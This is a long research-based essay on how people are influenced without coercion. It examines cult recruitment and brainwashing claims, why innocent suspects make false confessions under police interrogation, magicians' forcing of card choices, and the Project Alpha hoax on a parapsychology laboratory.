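The word "brainwashing" entered English in the 1950s to describe what Chinese and Korean communists did to prisoners, whom they confined, starved, kept awake and often tortured. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton published an influential book on Chinese "thought reform" in 1961, and in the 1970s the psychologist Margaret Singer and others applied the idea to new religious groups. According to Barker's 1986 review, psychologists and psychiatrists who followed Lifton tended to see membership as something a group did to a helpless victim, while sociologists tended to dismiss this view, with some exceptions on each side.

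Singer's side had a plausible mechanism, since a group that controls a guest's schedule, company and information can keep them from discussing a doubt with anyone who shares it, without locking a door. Singer also argued that methods relying on affection worked even better than force. Her critics, whom *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* quotes, replied that the research she cited was about physical coercion, which hadn't worked very well either. Edgar Schein, who studied the Chinese treatment of American prisoners of war, thought the programme was a relative failure given the effort involved.

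Both camps had interests in the outcome. Singer earned a considerable part of her income from court cases about cults. Some of the sociologists accepted invitations to conferences that the Unification Church paid for, and Barker publicly defended accepting them.

The camps also relied on different witnesses. Supporters of the brainwashing theory relied mainly on former members, especially those who had been through "deprogramming", in which hired men kidnapped a member and held him until he renounced the group. In one survey of 426 former members, about 70% had been through it. Barker reports that people who left on their own were considerably less hostile to their old groups. A sample of deprogrammed members is therefore another case of selecting on the outcome. But current members are poor witnesses too, because someone who has given up a career for a church has a strong reason to say the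 choice was free.

In Barker's count, 90% of potential recruits refused to join the church, and most of those who joined left voluntarily within two years. These figures contradict what anxious parents were hearing in the 1970s, that the church's techniques were almost irresistible and that their children would never get out without a deprogrammer.

The workshop may still have made people more likely to join. If 2% of the London guests would have joined after reading a leaflet, the workshop multiplied the rate by five. If 10% would have joined anyway, it had no effect. Barker would have counted the same number of converts in either case. Her comparison groups could show whether members were unusual people, but measuring the workshop's effect would require offering the same doctrine to similar people who did not attend.

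Defenders of the mind-control theory compare mind control to a net, which still exists even if most fish swim through the holes. They are right that a method of influence need not work on everyone. But they also define mind control by its conditions rather than its results, so no recruitment figure could count against the theory, and the theory could not predict what will happen to the next guest.

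The attrition figures also show little about whether recruiters deceived people, because a person can choose freely among facts that someone else has selected. Barker concluded that joining was much closer to rational choice than to irresistible brainwashing, but recruiters could still have lied a good deal at first contact.

The figures also don't show what a group can get from the members who stay. Some sociologists who take brainwashing seriously, including Benjamin Zablocki, treat it as a way of keeping members rather than recruiting them. The worst case is Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where the American preacher Jim Jones and more than 900 of his followers died in November 1978. Most of the adults drank cyanide in a ritual the community had rehearsed several times, though it is not certain how many did so willingly. Gunmen shot several people who tried to escape, and nearly 300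 of the dead were under 17. Barker writes that the anti-cult movement's literature had not featured Jones's group before the deaths.

### Friends first, beliefs later

Lofland and Stark explained conversion by the recruit's circumstances and social ties, without assuming brainwashing or a careful weighing of doctrine. They followed the church's first American branch from early 1962 to mid-1963, when it had 21 converts, and collected full information on 15 of them. They proposed seven conditions for total conversion. Four concern the recruit's life by the time the group appears: lasting and painful tension, a habit of looking for religious solutions, dissatisfaction with the religions on offer, and a turning point such as a failed exam or a move to a new city. The other three are social. The recruit forms a bond with a member, has no close outsider who objects effectively, and then spends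 time with members every day.

Friendship usually came before belief. In Lofland and Stark's words, "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". A convert they call Lester was a graduate student in linguistics who had won a prestigious fellowship. Weeks after turning his life over to the church's missionary, he told an observer that he still hadn't entirely reconciled her doctrine with his intellect. He said that she kept answering his questions and that he was beginning to close the holes he had found. Lester had committed himself before he fully believed, and he then used his intelligence to repair the doctrine.

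An outside relationship could pull just as strongly. A newly married university student had grown close to Lester and the missionary, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he rushed in before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was finished with the group. His marriage had drawn him away while he still thought the group's message was probably true, and he took months to stop believing it.

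Iannaccone adds that the missionary won no converts through lectures, press releases or radio spots, and that her first three converts were young housewives who lived next door to one another. He considers the importance of personal ties a law of conversion that scores of later studies have confirmed.

The full seven-part model has less support. Lofland and Stark built it from a small number of converts and then tested it on the same people, almost all of whom could presumably recall some past tension when asked. Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, found little support for the whole sequence in a Buddhist movement. Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, compared ten case studies and singled out bonds with members and intensive contact. Lofland maintained that the model was never meant for wider use, according to an encyclopedia entry by Breschel.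 The social conditions therefore have better support than the psychological ones.

If ties to outsiders matter this much, deprogramming was a poor remedy. Barker saw that members kidnapped for deprogramming frequently returned to their group more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents. The parents had damaged the relationship most likely to bring their child home. Most members would have left anyway.

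### Educated, sceptical and forewarned recruits

Education did not keep people out of the Unification Church. Barker's 2018 article describes its Western recruits as disproportionately young, white, well educated and middle class. But the church sought out students, so this pattern may reflect whom it invited, just as the profile of defrauded investors may reflect whom fraudsters approach. In The Harvard Crimson's *The Road Not Taken*, an Ivy League student or graduate who had recently left the church said that a Harvard or MIT student would "go just as fast as anyone" once it got hold of him, but this is only one former member's opinion.

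Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the usual example of a cult that recruited scientists. Masami Tsuchiya, a trained chemist, led the production of the gas, and Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon, released some of it on a train. Their cases show that scientific training does not make a person immune to recruitment. To judge whether scientists are easy to recruit, we would also need to know how many met the group and walked away. The cases also provide little evidence about whether forewarning protects people, since a chemistry degree doesn't teach how religious groups recruit.

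The Columbia student with the missing backpack is a closer match for a forewarned gatekeeper. He went to Barrytown to research the church, having studied its doctrine, which he opposed, and its politics, which he loathed. After two days he seriously doubted beliefs he had held since he was thirteen. He later credited his escape to luck and cigarettes. After those two days, he began slipping out of the dormitory at night to smoke, which was against the rules, and met four other young men doing the same. They compared their doubts in secret and two days later openly refused to cooperate with the buddy system.

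His account suggests that preparation may not stop the pressure from working, and that talking privately with other doubters can help a good deal. But it is one man's description of his own state of mind, and he did not join. Barker also knew what the workshops were for when she attended them, and she didn't join either. Both had research to write, which gave them a role that ordinary guests lacked.

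Evidence on forewarned recruits is otherwise very thin. Neither Barker nor Lofland and Stark ran a comparison in which they warned some guests but not others. Many of the Londoners who attended workshops in 1979 had probably read something alarming about Moon, and the Jonestown deaths had happened only about six weeks before the year began, so bad publicity may partly explain why 90% refused. Recent work has not filled the gap. Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues (2026), in *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, surveyed 232 Italian psychologists about their knowledge and professional experience of abusive groups. The survey can help show whether professionals feel prepared to recognise such a group, but not whether preparation helps people resist one.

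A 1980 survey of about 1,000 high-school students around San Francisco included a hypothetical invitation to a cult's meeting. Among students whom no recruiter had ever approached, those who had heard of "cults", "communes" and "sects" were less willing to consider the invitation, though they may have differed from the others in other ways. Ninety per cent of the students surveyed said that the "Moonies" were a cult, but only 64% said so of the Unification Church and 38% of CARP, the church's student branch. All three names refer to the same movement, so a student on guard against Moonies could easily have accepted an invitation from CARP.

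## Why do innocent people confess after being told their rights?

American police must warn suspects in custody of their rights before questioning them, whereas guests at the Unification Church's workshops had to piece together their own warnings, often from newspapers. Since the Supreme Court decided *Miranda v. Arizona* in 1966, officers have had to tell suspects that they may stay silent, that prosecutors can use their words against them, and that they have a right to a lawyer. Suspects are gatekeepers because only they can supply a confession, and the warning makes their right to refuse unusually clear. Some innocent suspects still confess after hearing it, even to murder.

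Kassin and colleagues single out four features of the situation that put innocent people at risk. Three are police tactics: holding the suspect alone for a long time, presenting false evidence, and minimization, which means making an act seem excusable or its consequences slight so that confessing feels safe. The fourth is the suspect's faith that the truth will emerge.

### Three kinds of false confession

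Some people confess falsely with no pressure from the police. In 2006 John Mark Karr volunteered a detailed confession to the murder of JonBenét Ramsey, which he had not committed and which remains unsolved. A few such people want notoriety, but the most common motive is probably to protect someone else. *False Confessions*, a review by Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski, describes a study in which 33% of Scottish prisoners said they had confessed falsely at least once. Of these, more than 62% said they had mainly been covering for another person, and only 4% said they had wanted to get away from the police. Nobody could check the prisoners' accounts, but they are a good reason not to attribute every false confession to manipulation.

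In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but confesses to escape the situation or gain something. In the best-known case, five teenagers confessed to taking part in the 1989 attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park. Each boy put the others at the centre of the crime, played down his own part and expected the police to release him afterwards. They retracted their confessions almost at once, but juries convicted them. They were cleared 13 years after the attack, when the real attacker confessed and his DNA matched.

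In an internalised false confession, the suspect comes to believe the accusation, as Peter Reilly did after police told him he had failed a polygraph. The belief often fades within days, but it can last for decades. In Nebraska, four of the defendants known as the Beatrice Six confessed to a murder after police said evidence implicated them and a police psychologist suggested they had repressed the memory. DNA tests cleared them 20 years later, but two of them still had vivid "memories" of the killing.

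Ofshe and Leo (1997), in *The Decision to Confess Falsely*, argue that compliant confessions are often rational responses to what the suspect has come to believe, even though trading years of freedom for a few hours of relief looks irrational. Drawing on more than 125 disputed interrogations, they describe how the interrogator first persuades the suspect that his position is hopeless, and then that confessing will improve it.

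Suppose an innocent man thinks he would serve 30 years if convicted of murder and five if he confessed to causing the death by accident. If he puts the chance of conviction at 5%, denying the crime carries an expected sentence of a year and a half, so he should deny it. If the police convince him that the chance is 90%, the expected sentence rises to 27 years, and confessing to an accident looks better. His arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the police have raised his estimate of the chance of conviction by lying about the evidence, and they may have led him to expect the five-year sentence by hinting at leniency.

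### Why do suspects give up their rights?

About 80% of American suspects waive their *Miranda* rights and agree to talk, according to several observational studies. Many of them are guilty and may hope to talk their way out of trouble. But an experiment by Saul Kassin and Rebecca Norwick suggests that innocent people are even more likely to waive them. An interrogator asked participants, some of whom had committed a mock theft, to sign a waiver. Of the innocent participants, 81% signed, compared with 36% of the guilty ones. The difference persisted when the interrogator seemed hostile and closed-minded. Most of the innocent participants explained that they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

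Kassin calls this state of mind the "phenomenology of innocence". It may come from people's belief that the world is fair and their tendency to overestimate how well others can see what they are thinking. In other experiments, innocent participants had a weaker physical stress response than guilty ones when accused of cheating. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder he did not commit, said he had told the police what they wanted to hear because he "thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end".

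Another explanation is that people do not understand the warning. In surveys that Kassin and colleagues cite, 46% of respondents believed that police could not legally use a remark against them if they had asked for it to be off the record, and 62% thought that saying "I might want a lawyer" was enough to claim the right to one. Inconsistent wording adds to the confusion, since researchers found more than 900 versions of the warning in use, from 21 to 231 words long. The stress of being accused also makes the warning harder to understand. But misunderstanding can't be the only explanation, because innocence made even participants who fully understood their rights more willing to sign.

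The way police present the warning matters too. Innocent participants waived their rights more often when the experimenter treated the right to silence as trivial, and when he simply began asking questions instead of explicitly setting out the choice. The law now favours simply beginning to ask questions, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that suspects who want to invoke the right to silence must say so. A suspect who does nothing will therefore be interrogated.

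The *Miranda* warning tells suspects that talking is dangerous, but not that officers may lie about the evidence, which the Supreme Court has allowed since 1969. This is like a bank telling its staff they can refuse any payment without mentioning forged invoices.

Despite the high waiver rate, the warning may have kept some innocent people free among the 20% who refuse to talk. Its effect is hard to measure because police give it to nearly everyone they question in custody, which leaves no good comparison group. In the mock theft, 64% of the guilty participants declined to sign the waiver. People can evidently act on the warning when they think it is meant for them, but innocent people often think it is meant for someone else. Those who waive their rights also give up a lawyer, who could have told them whether the police were bluffing.

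### Long custody and isolation

In observational studies in Britain and the United States, the great majority of interrogations lasted between half an hour and two hours, and 631 North American investigators estimated an average of 1.6 hours. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo examined 125 false confessions from 1971 to 2002, and the length of the interrogation was recorded for 47 of them. Of these 47 interrogations, the mean length was 16.3 hours, and nearly three-quarters lasted between six and 24 hours.

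Welner and colleagues object that this figure includes waiting as well as questioning. Six hours in a cell followed by one hour of questioning would count as seven hours. Kassin and colleagues acknowledge that the times include breaks, but they regard isolation as a pressure in itself. In one experiment, people who faced a physical stressor alone had larger rises in blood pressure and stress hormones than people with a supportive companion. Welner and colleagues cite recordings of juvenile suspects during breaks, most of whom sat quietly, rested their heads on the table or slept. But how bored a suspect looks during a break is a poor guide to how well they will resist questioning late at night.

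A bigger problem with comparing 16.3 hours to 1.6 is that the gap may partly reflect the seriousness of the crimes. False confessions are especially common among exonerations for homicide, and police probably question murder suspects for longer than shoplifters whether or not anyone confesses. A fairer comparison would be with innocent murder suspects who were held just as long and refused to confess, but no archive of such cases exists. In one study of offenders with mental illness, interrogations of six hours or more were as common among those who said their confession was true as among those who said it was false, so long questioning may produce more confessions of both kinds.

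The evidence on sleep is better because it includes randomized experiments. Steven Frenda and colleagues kept some participants awake all night, let others sleep, and the next morning accused them all of something they had not done. Those kept awake were more likely to sign a confession. Kassin and colleagues report that the odds of signing were 4.5 times higher among participants who said they were very sleepy. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* gives a similar figure for sleep-deprived people but calls the experimental evidence preliminary.

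### False evidence

In the most famous experiment on false confessions, published in 1996, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel asked students to type on a keyboard without touching a particular key. The researchers made the computer crash, and the experimenter accused each student of pressing the forbidden key, though none had. With no witness, 48% signed a confession. When a woman posing as another participant said she had seen the student press the key, 94% signed, and a significant number also came to believe they had done it.

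Russano, Meissner and colleagues, in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, explain a weakness in the experiment. Anyone typing quickly might hit the wrong key, so the students could reasonably wonder whether they had, whereas a murder suspect normally knows whether he killed someone. It is sensible for an uncertain student to believe an eyewitness, and part of the jump from 48% to 94% may have come from students who were sincerely persuaded by the false account.

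In a later experiment, Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade doctored a video to show participants taking money from the bank in a gambling game. All the participants confessed, and most believed they were guilty. Other researchers repeated the computer-crash result even when confessing carried a financial penalty.

Kassin and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis that put the odds ratio for false evidence at 2.88 compared with direct questioning, where the interrogator just asks whether the person did it. The published version, *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), pools 29 experiments and gives 2.98 (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 5.59). An odds ratio of 2.98 means roughly triple the odds, not triple the probability. If 20 out of 100 innocent people confessed under direct questioning, about 43 would confess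 when faced with false evidence. Catlin and colleagues advise caution about the 2.98 estimate because the model behind it showed signs of inconsistency.

A suspect can try to check what the police tell him, but the police may control the check too. Roman Zadorov, a Ukrainian immigrant in Israel, denied killing a girl even after detectives said they had found her blood on his toolbox and clothes. That night he asked his cellmate whether police could make up evidence. The cellmate, an undercover detective, assured him that they wouldn't. Zadorov confessed, and a court later overturned his conviction. Asking someone else was sensible, but like the barman who used the fraudster's counterfeit-detecting pen, he relied on a check supplied by the people deceiving him.

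Police sometimes bluff instead, saying they have evidence they haven't examined yet, without claiming that it proves guilt. Jennifer Perillo and Kassin found that this made innocent participants more likely to confess, even though it should frighten only the guilty. In one version, the experimenter accused students of cheating and told some that a camera had recorded the session. Half of the innocent students who were told this signed a confession.

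Buckley (2025), in *Why do the courts reject the premise from false confession experts*, objects that the students had been led to think signing would do them no harm if the recording cleared them. Kassin similarly thinks that innocent people hear a bluff as a promise that the evidence will clear them later. On both accounts, people gave in because they expected a later check to correct the mistake. An employee who approves a doubtful payment because the auditors will look at it anyway makes the same assumption.

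### Minimization

An interrogator who minimizes a crime might say that the victim provoked the attack, or that anyone on such low pay would have stolen. He doesn't promise leniency, but people routinely infer more than a speaker says, and in 1991 Kassin and Karlyn McNall tested whether they infer a promise from such remarks. Participants read one of three versions of a real murder interrogation, in which the detective offered leniency, blamed the victim, or did neither. Those who read the victim-blaming version expected a lighter sentence than those who read the version with neither tactic, as if the detective had explicitly offered leniency.

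A later study replicated the effect and found that readers expected less punishment without thinking anyone had promised leniency. In another, participants inferred leniency from minimization but still rated the tactic as respectful, ethical and harmless. A person who has learned to be suspicious of deals could therefore miss the implied offer. American courts tend to miss it too, because they usually exclude confessions that follow an explicit promise of leniency but admit those that follow minimization.

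Russano and colleagues ran an experiment in which they paired each student with an accomplice and told the two to solve certain logic problems individually. In half the sessions the accomplice asked for help, and most students gave it, which broke the rules. An experimenter who did not know who was guilty then accused every student of sharing answers and asked for a signed confession. He also said that the professor was upset and might treat it as cheating. The experimenter offered some students sympathy and excuses, some a deal, some both and some neither. Under the deal, students could settle the matter by returning for another session without credit.

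| What the experimenter used | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% |
| A deal | 72% | 14% |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

These students knew whether they had helped, so the result avoids the main problem with the computer crash experiment. Minimization also greatly increased true confessions, which shows why interrogators like it. But it makes a confession weaker evidence. If half of all suspects were guilty, about 88% of the confessions obtained with neither tactic would be true, but only 67% of those obtained with both. The percentages for innocent students are rough because each group had only about 37 of them, so 6% is two people.

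Welner and colleagues distinguish moral minimization, which makes the act seem understandable, from legal minimization, which suggests a lighter punishment. Interrogators who learn the Reid technique, the most influential American method, are taught to use moral minimization and warned against legal minimization. The distinction is reasonable, and the experimenter partly blurred it by also suggesting that signing was in the student's interest. But the transcript studies indicate that listeners infer a lighter punishment from moral minimization, so an interrogator can't separate the two through careful wording alone.

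The pooled evidence is weaker for minimization than for false evidence. Kassin and colleagues quote an odds ratio of 2.61 for minimization against direct questioning, from the 2023 meta-analysis, but in the published version Catlin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them. They found that the odds of a false confession were about four times higher with minimization than with information-gathering interviews, which rely on rapport and open questions, though the interval is wide (about 1.2 to 12.5).

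### Do trained people hold out?

Military professionals have confessed under interrogation too, not only students and frightened teenagers. *On 'modified human agents'* recounts how Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other American airmen captured in the Korean War publicly confessed to waging germ warfare against North Korea. The United States denied the charge. Newspapers attributed such confessions to sophisticated mental techniques based on Pavlov's work, and the scandal helped to popularise the word "brainwashing". *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator* reports that experts who studied the interrogations had little success in correcting the public's idea of them.

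The airmen's confessions prove that people with military training can still confess falsely. They don't show how often training fails, because the figure of 36 includes only airmen who confessed. Captors in Korea also used physical coercion, which left airmen no safe way to refuse. Their cases are therefore a poor model for a bank employee or an engineer who can end the conversation and go home.

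Danial Williams, an American sailor, falsely confessed to a murder in much more ordinary conditions, between five and six in the morning, after police had questioned him for 11 hours. The navy had probably taught him little about resisting police interrogation, but even training is unlikely to cancel the effects of exhaustion. Kassin and colleagues note that lack of sleep impairs the performance of medical interns and fighter pilots as well as students.

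Researchers have more measured evidence about the professionals who must decide whether to believe a confession. Detectives, forensic examiners and judges are gatekeepers, because any of them can stop a false confession from leading to a wrongful conviction. In one study, researchers filmed prisoners confessing both to crimes they had committed and to crimes they had not. Police investigators were no better than students at telling which confessions were true, but they were more confident.

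A confession can also affect evidence that is supposed to be independent. Itiel Dror and David Charlton gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the same experts had judged correctly in earlier cases, but added misleading information to some pairs, such as that the suspect had confessed. The experts changed 17% of their correct judgments. The sample was very small, but confessions can affect alibi witnesses too. In another experiment, participants had been with a woman at the time of a staged theft. When they heard that she denied stealing, 95% continued to vouch for her, but only 45% did when they heard that she had confessed.

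Judges can recognise that a confession was coerced and still be influenced by it. Wallace and Kassin gave 132 experienced judges a summary of a criminal case. Most of those who read about a high-pressure interrogation called the confession coerced and said a court should not have admitted it. But they were still more likely to find the defendant guilty than judges whose summary included no confession.

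False confessions persuade professionals partly because they contain accurate details. Brandon Garrett examined 66 false confessions by people later exonerated by DNA evidence and found that 62 included facts about the crime that were not public. Police had often passed these on, sometimes without realising it. James Trainum, a retired detective, watched a recording of one of his interrogations years later and found that he had shown the suspect evidence, which she then worked into her confession. He hadn't noticed at the time because he was so sure she was guilty.

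### Do the experiments apply to real interrogations?

Critics argue that the experiments reveal little about real suspects, because a student who signs a confession risks an awkward meeting with a professor, while a murder suspect risks decades in prison. Welner and colleagues point out that 23 of the 29 studies in the meta-analysis used students, and that none used real suspects, investigators or crimes. They also say that no study has shown moral minimization causing an innocent person to confess to a major crime. Laura Farrugia's 2025 review, also titled *False Confessions*, supports their description of the field. Of 230 studies, 130 were experiments, 89 were surveys and only 11 analysed real cases or interrogations.

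The critics are right that the percentages don't transfer to real interrogations. The experiments don't show that 94% of innocent murder suspects would confess if a witness lied. The real rate could be higher or lower, because a real suspect has far more reason to hold out, but real interrogators have many hours to wear him down and much more frightening things to say. Ethics rules prevent researchers from accusing volunteers of murder, so experiments are unlikely to settle which effect is larger. They do show that false evidence can make innocent people confess when nothing else about the situation changes.

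Case archives show that innocent people sometimes confess even when the stakes are high. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents in pools of blood. After he had spent several hours denying the attack, a detective told him that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker, though his father was still in a coma. Tankleff broke down and confessed, and it took 18 years to clear him.

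Buckley, who writes for John E. Reid and Associates, the firm that teaches the Reid technique, thinks researchers blame investigators' lies for false confessions that other misconduct caused. He says that in every case they cite, investigators also used threats, promises, excessively long questioning or other coercion. He relies on J. Pete Blair's study of the first 110 DNA exonerations, which found no case in which a cognitively normal person falsely confessed without coercive tactics.

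Blair's result is useful, but it supports Buckley's argument less than he suggests. Blair counted extremely long interrogations as coercive, and Kassin and colleagues also consider them a main risk, so the two sides partly agree. If lies and coercion nearly always occur together in the archive, it also can't show that the lies were harmless, because they may have made the coercion more effective. Separating their effects requires an experiment, the kind of evidence Buckley rejects. Buckley's firm has a commercial interest in the outcome, though Kassin also helped run many of the experiments his own review cites.

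Welner and colleagues object that Drizin and Leo's 125 cases include false guilty pleas, partial admissions and people whose innocence prosecutors still dispute. They would count only cases where, for example, the crime never happened or DNA identified a culprit unconnected to the person who confessed. That is a sensible standard for studying causes, although it would leave out innocent people who have no such proof. They still accept that some innocent suspects have confessed to serious crimes after being falsely told they had failed a polygraph.

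Field studies involve real stakes, but researchers usually can't tell who was innocent. Hayley Cleary and Ray Bull surveyed 249 inmates and found that the length of an interrogation had no effect on whether they fully confessed. The strongest predictor was having already intended to confess. Welner and colleagues take this as evidence that interrogation tactics matter little. But most of the inmates were presumably guilty, so the study mainly concerns true confessions. It also relies on prisoners' own accounts, which Welner and colleagues consider unreliable when prisoners say they confessed falsely.

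Recordings of interrogations don't depend on anyone's memory. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* describes how John Pearse and Gisli Gudjonsson checked every five-minute segment of interviews from 18 serious criminal cases for 39 tactics. The tactics fell into three groups, which the researchers called intimidation, robust challenge and manipulation. Police typically combined them. This is good evidence of what happens before resistance breaks down, but it can't show which tactic was responsible or how many suspects faced the same combination and kept denying.

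Buckley also argues that American courts keep admitting confessions that follow lies about evidence. But the courts are deciding whether the suspect spoke voluntarily, not whether lying makes innocent people more likely to confess. They have also treated forged evidence differently from spoken lies. One court threw out a confession because police had fabricated laboratory reports, although they could lawfully have told the suspect the same thing aloud.

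Buckley's practical advice is more cautious than his argument. He recommends that investigators generally avoid lying about evidence that would seem to settle the case, citing the direction of recent laws and rulings. He also says they should not lie about evidence to immature young suspects, or to anyone who admits he may have committed the crime but can't remember doing it.

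## What do magicians and mentalists show about influence that goes unnoticed?

Unlike a suspect under interrogation, who usually knows that someone is pressing him, a spectator who picks a card from a magician's deck often feels no pressure, even when the magician chose the card beforehand. Magicians call this forcing, and *A framework for using magic to study the mind* defines it as influencing a person's choice without the person being aware of it. Mentalists, who appear to read minds or predict decisions, also use forcing. Forcing interests psychologists because its effects can be large, whereas cues that people don't consciously see usually have small effects.

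### Steering a choice and fixing its outcome

Some forces change which option the spectator picks, while others leave the pick free and control what follows from it. *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* gives a simple example of outcome control, in which the magician discards each card the spectator chooses until she chooses the one he wants, so her choices cannot change the result.

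Suppose a fraudster asks a bank employee whether to send a payment to a supplier's London account or its Dublin account, and he controls both. Even if she weighs the question carefully and chooses without any nudge, he gets the money. Making her harder to influence would not help, because she would still have to notice that both payments go to him and that he never offered her the option of refusing.

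*Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015) measured how well a magician can steer a person's choice. Jay Olson, a professional magician and a graduate student in psychiatry, approached 118 people on streets and university campuses. He asked each person to choose a card by glancing at one as he flicked through a deck. The flick took about half a second and made one card more prominent than the rest. According to McGill University's *Researchers show how magicians sway decision-making*, 98% chose that card, compared with about 2% expected by chance, and nine in ten felt they had chosen freely. Many invented reasons for their choice. One woman said she chose the ten of hearts because hearts are common.

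Boing Boing's *McGill researchers show how magicians sway decision-making* (2015) gives the count as 103 out of 105, so the percentage apparently leaves out 13 of the people Olson approached. Even if all 13 had chosen another card, the rate would be 87%.

A similar force is much weaker on film. In an experiment in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose*, researchers showed people in a laboratory recordings of 103 riffles in which a magician kept one card in view for longer. Participants chose the longest-shown card in 20.8% of trials, about ten times the chance rate but far below 98%. The magicians and procedures differed, and a live performer may be able to adjust his timing to the person in front of him.

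In 2020 Alice Pailhès and Gustav Kuhn tested a force that relies on hints in conversation. The performer makes a diamond shape with his hands and draws threes in the air while asking people to imagine a card. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that 17.8% of the audience wrote down the three of diamonds, while 38.9% chose a three of any suit and 33.3% chose a diamond. These percentages fit a sample of 90 people, 16 of whom chose the exact card. Chance would give 1.9% for the exact card, 7.7% for a three and 25% for a diamond. The hints evidently worked well for the number, but luck could account for the extra diamonds.

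People don't imagine cards at random, however, so a better comparison is with people who saw no hints. Pailhès and Kuhn also used videos, and people whose video included the hints chose the three of diamonds significantly more often than people whose video didn't. According to the abstract quoted in *Conversational primes influence choices* (Bownds, 2020), many participants chose the target card while feeling free and in control. Those who chose it felt no less free than those who didn't.

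A feeling of having chosen freely is therefore weak evidence that nobody steered the choice. But the participants had nothing at stake in these choices. Someone who doesn't care which card she gets has no reason to resist a nudge, whereas a bank employee has a strong reason to care where £40,000 goes. Neither experiment tested whether a force can overcome an existing preference.

The success rates also apply only to particular tricks. Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* describes how researchers failed to repeat key findings about subtle cues and social behaviour, so a new claim of this kind needs its own test. Magicians can be good judges of how often a force works. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* reports that 52% of participants took the target card in a force that depends on a card's position in a row, close to the magicians'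 average estimate of 57%. Magicians' public explanations of their tricks are less reliable, because they may be part of the act. In an experiment described in *Fake science*, an amateur magician used a magic trick to find a hidden coin four times out of four, while telling students that he was reading tiny facial expressions and muscle movements.

### Project Alpha

In 1979 the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell funded a laboratory for psychical research at Washington University in St Louis. Its director, the physicist Peter Phillips, chose to study people who claimed to bend metal with their minds. James Randi, a magician famous for exposing psychics, wrote to offer advice. According to Storm and Phillips in *The Project Alpha Papers*, two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, had meanwhile suggested a hoax to Randi. That November they arrived at the laboratory separately,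 each claiming to be psychic.

Randi's first letter listed 11 pitfalls. He told the researchers not to let a subject change the procedure during a test, to use one object at a time and to mark it permanently. He also offered to watch for trickery himself, but Phillips declined, reportedly because he considered Randi a showman rather than an impartial critic. A Washington Post article enclosed in the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983) puts the number of warning letters at 22. Phillips later pointed out that only one of them said explicitly that Shaw and Edwards were frauds, and that it came after he had asked for Randi's advice.

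In the early sessions, the researchers ignored much of this advice. They put out many spoons at once and identified them with paper labels on loops of string. Shaw and Edwards complained that the labels got in the way, took them off and put them back on different spoons. When the researchers measured the spoons again, some seemed to have bent. One camera operator watched closely for sleight of hand, so Edwards picked him as an assistant, and a less skilled operator took over the camera. If a test became too strict, the two could blame "bad vibrations" and decline to take part.

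In another test, Edwards had to describe pictures inside stapled envelopes. The researchers left him alone with the envelopes in a quiet room and planned to look for tampering afterwards. He pulled out the staples, looked at the pictures and put the staples back, but he dropped one and couldn't find it in the dark. Just before someone opened the envelope, he asked to feel it once more, announced what was inside and ripped it open himself. The planned check was sensible, but the researchers let him destroy the evidence and recorded a success.

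Phillips told the Post that he had at one point been "80 percent sure" that the powers were real. He and his colleague Mark Shafer wrote in an early report that Edwards had never been allowed to touch some keys that were later found bent. Edwards said he had picked them up and bent them while the researchers looked elsewhere.

There were other clues. Krippner's review *The Project Alpha Papers* (2016) recounts how the pair climbed into the laboratory through a window one night and left signs of psychic activity for the staff to find. The possibility that "a couple of young rascals" had done it came up at the time, but Phillips didn't mention it to his staff because he could see no real motive for such a trick.

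Phillips started with loose controls because he regarded the first sessions as exploratory and did not want to miss a genuine effect by being too strict too soon. Krippner notes that Phillips could even cite a letter in which Randi recommended "starting out with essentially loose controls" and tightening them gradually. This is a reasonable way to look for something unusual, provided that nobody becomes convinced by results from the loosely controlled sessions.

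In August 1981 Phillips showed a video of Shaw and Edwards at a parapsychology convention, along with a tape from Randi showing similar effects. He called the effects suggestive and asked for advice. Experienced parapsychologists were sceptical, and two passed on a rumour that Randi was behind the pair. Phillips then followed Randi's advice, and the pair's apparent powers disappeared. The laboratory stopped working with them in 1982, and Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983.

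The researchers therefore did correct their mistake, though many press accounts left this out. Phillips also stressed that they had never published a conclusive claim. He acknowledged, however, that he added qualifiers such as "apparently" to their first paper only after talking to Randi and hearing the rumour. The CIA memo defended the laboratory and accused Randi of gross distortions. Its author was hardly neutral, since the memo was meant to prepare for questions from Congress about a secret government programme of psychic research.

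Phillips's scientific training didn't help him much because physicists seldom study anything that tries to fool them. They learn to guard against faulty instruments and their own wishful thinking, but not against a subject who waits for them to look away. Phillips said he had trusted his subjects completely. When the science writer Martin Gardner argued that he should have suspected them from the start and used hidden cameras, Phillips replied that the university's research-ethics committee would have objected.

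Krippner gives an example of the expertise that was missing. Colleagues of the Scottish parapsychologist John Beloff tested a young man who claimed to bend metal inside a sealed cube. He worked on the cube at home, and they couldn't find any sign of tampering. Randi examined it and told them that someone had taken it apart and put it back together. Once they knew this, they could see how. He never bent anything in the tamper-proof versions that followed.

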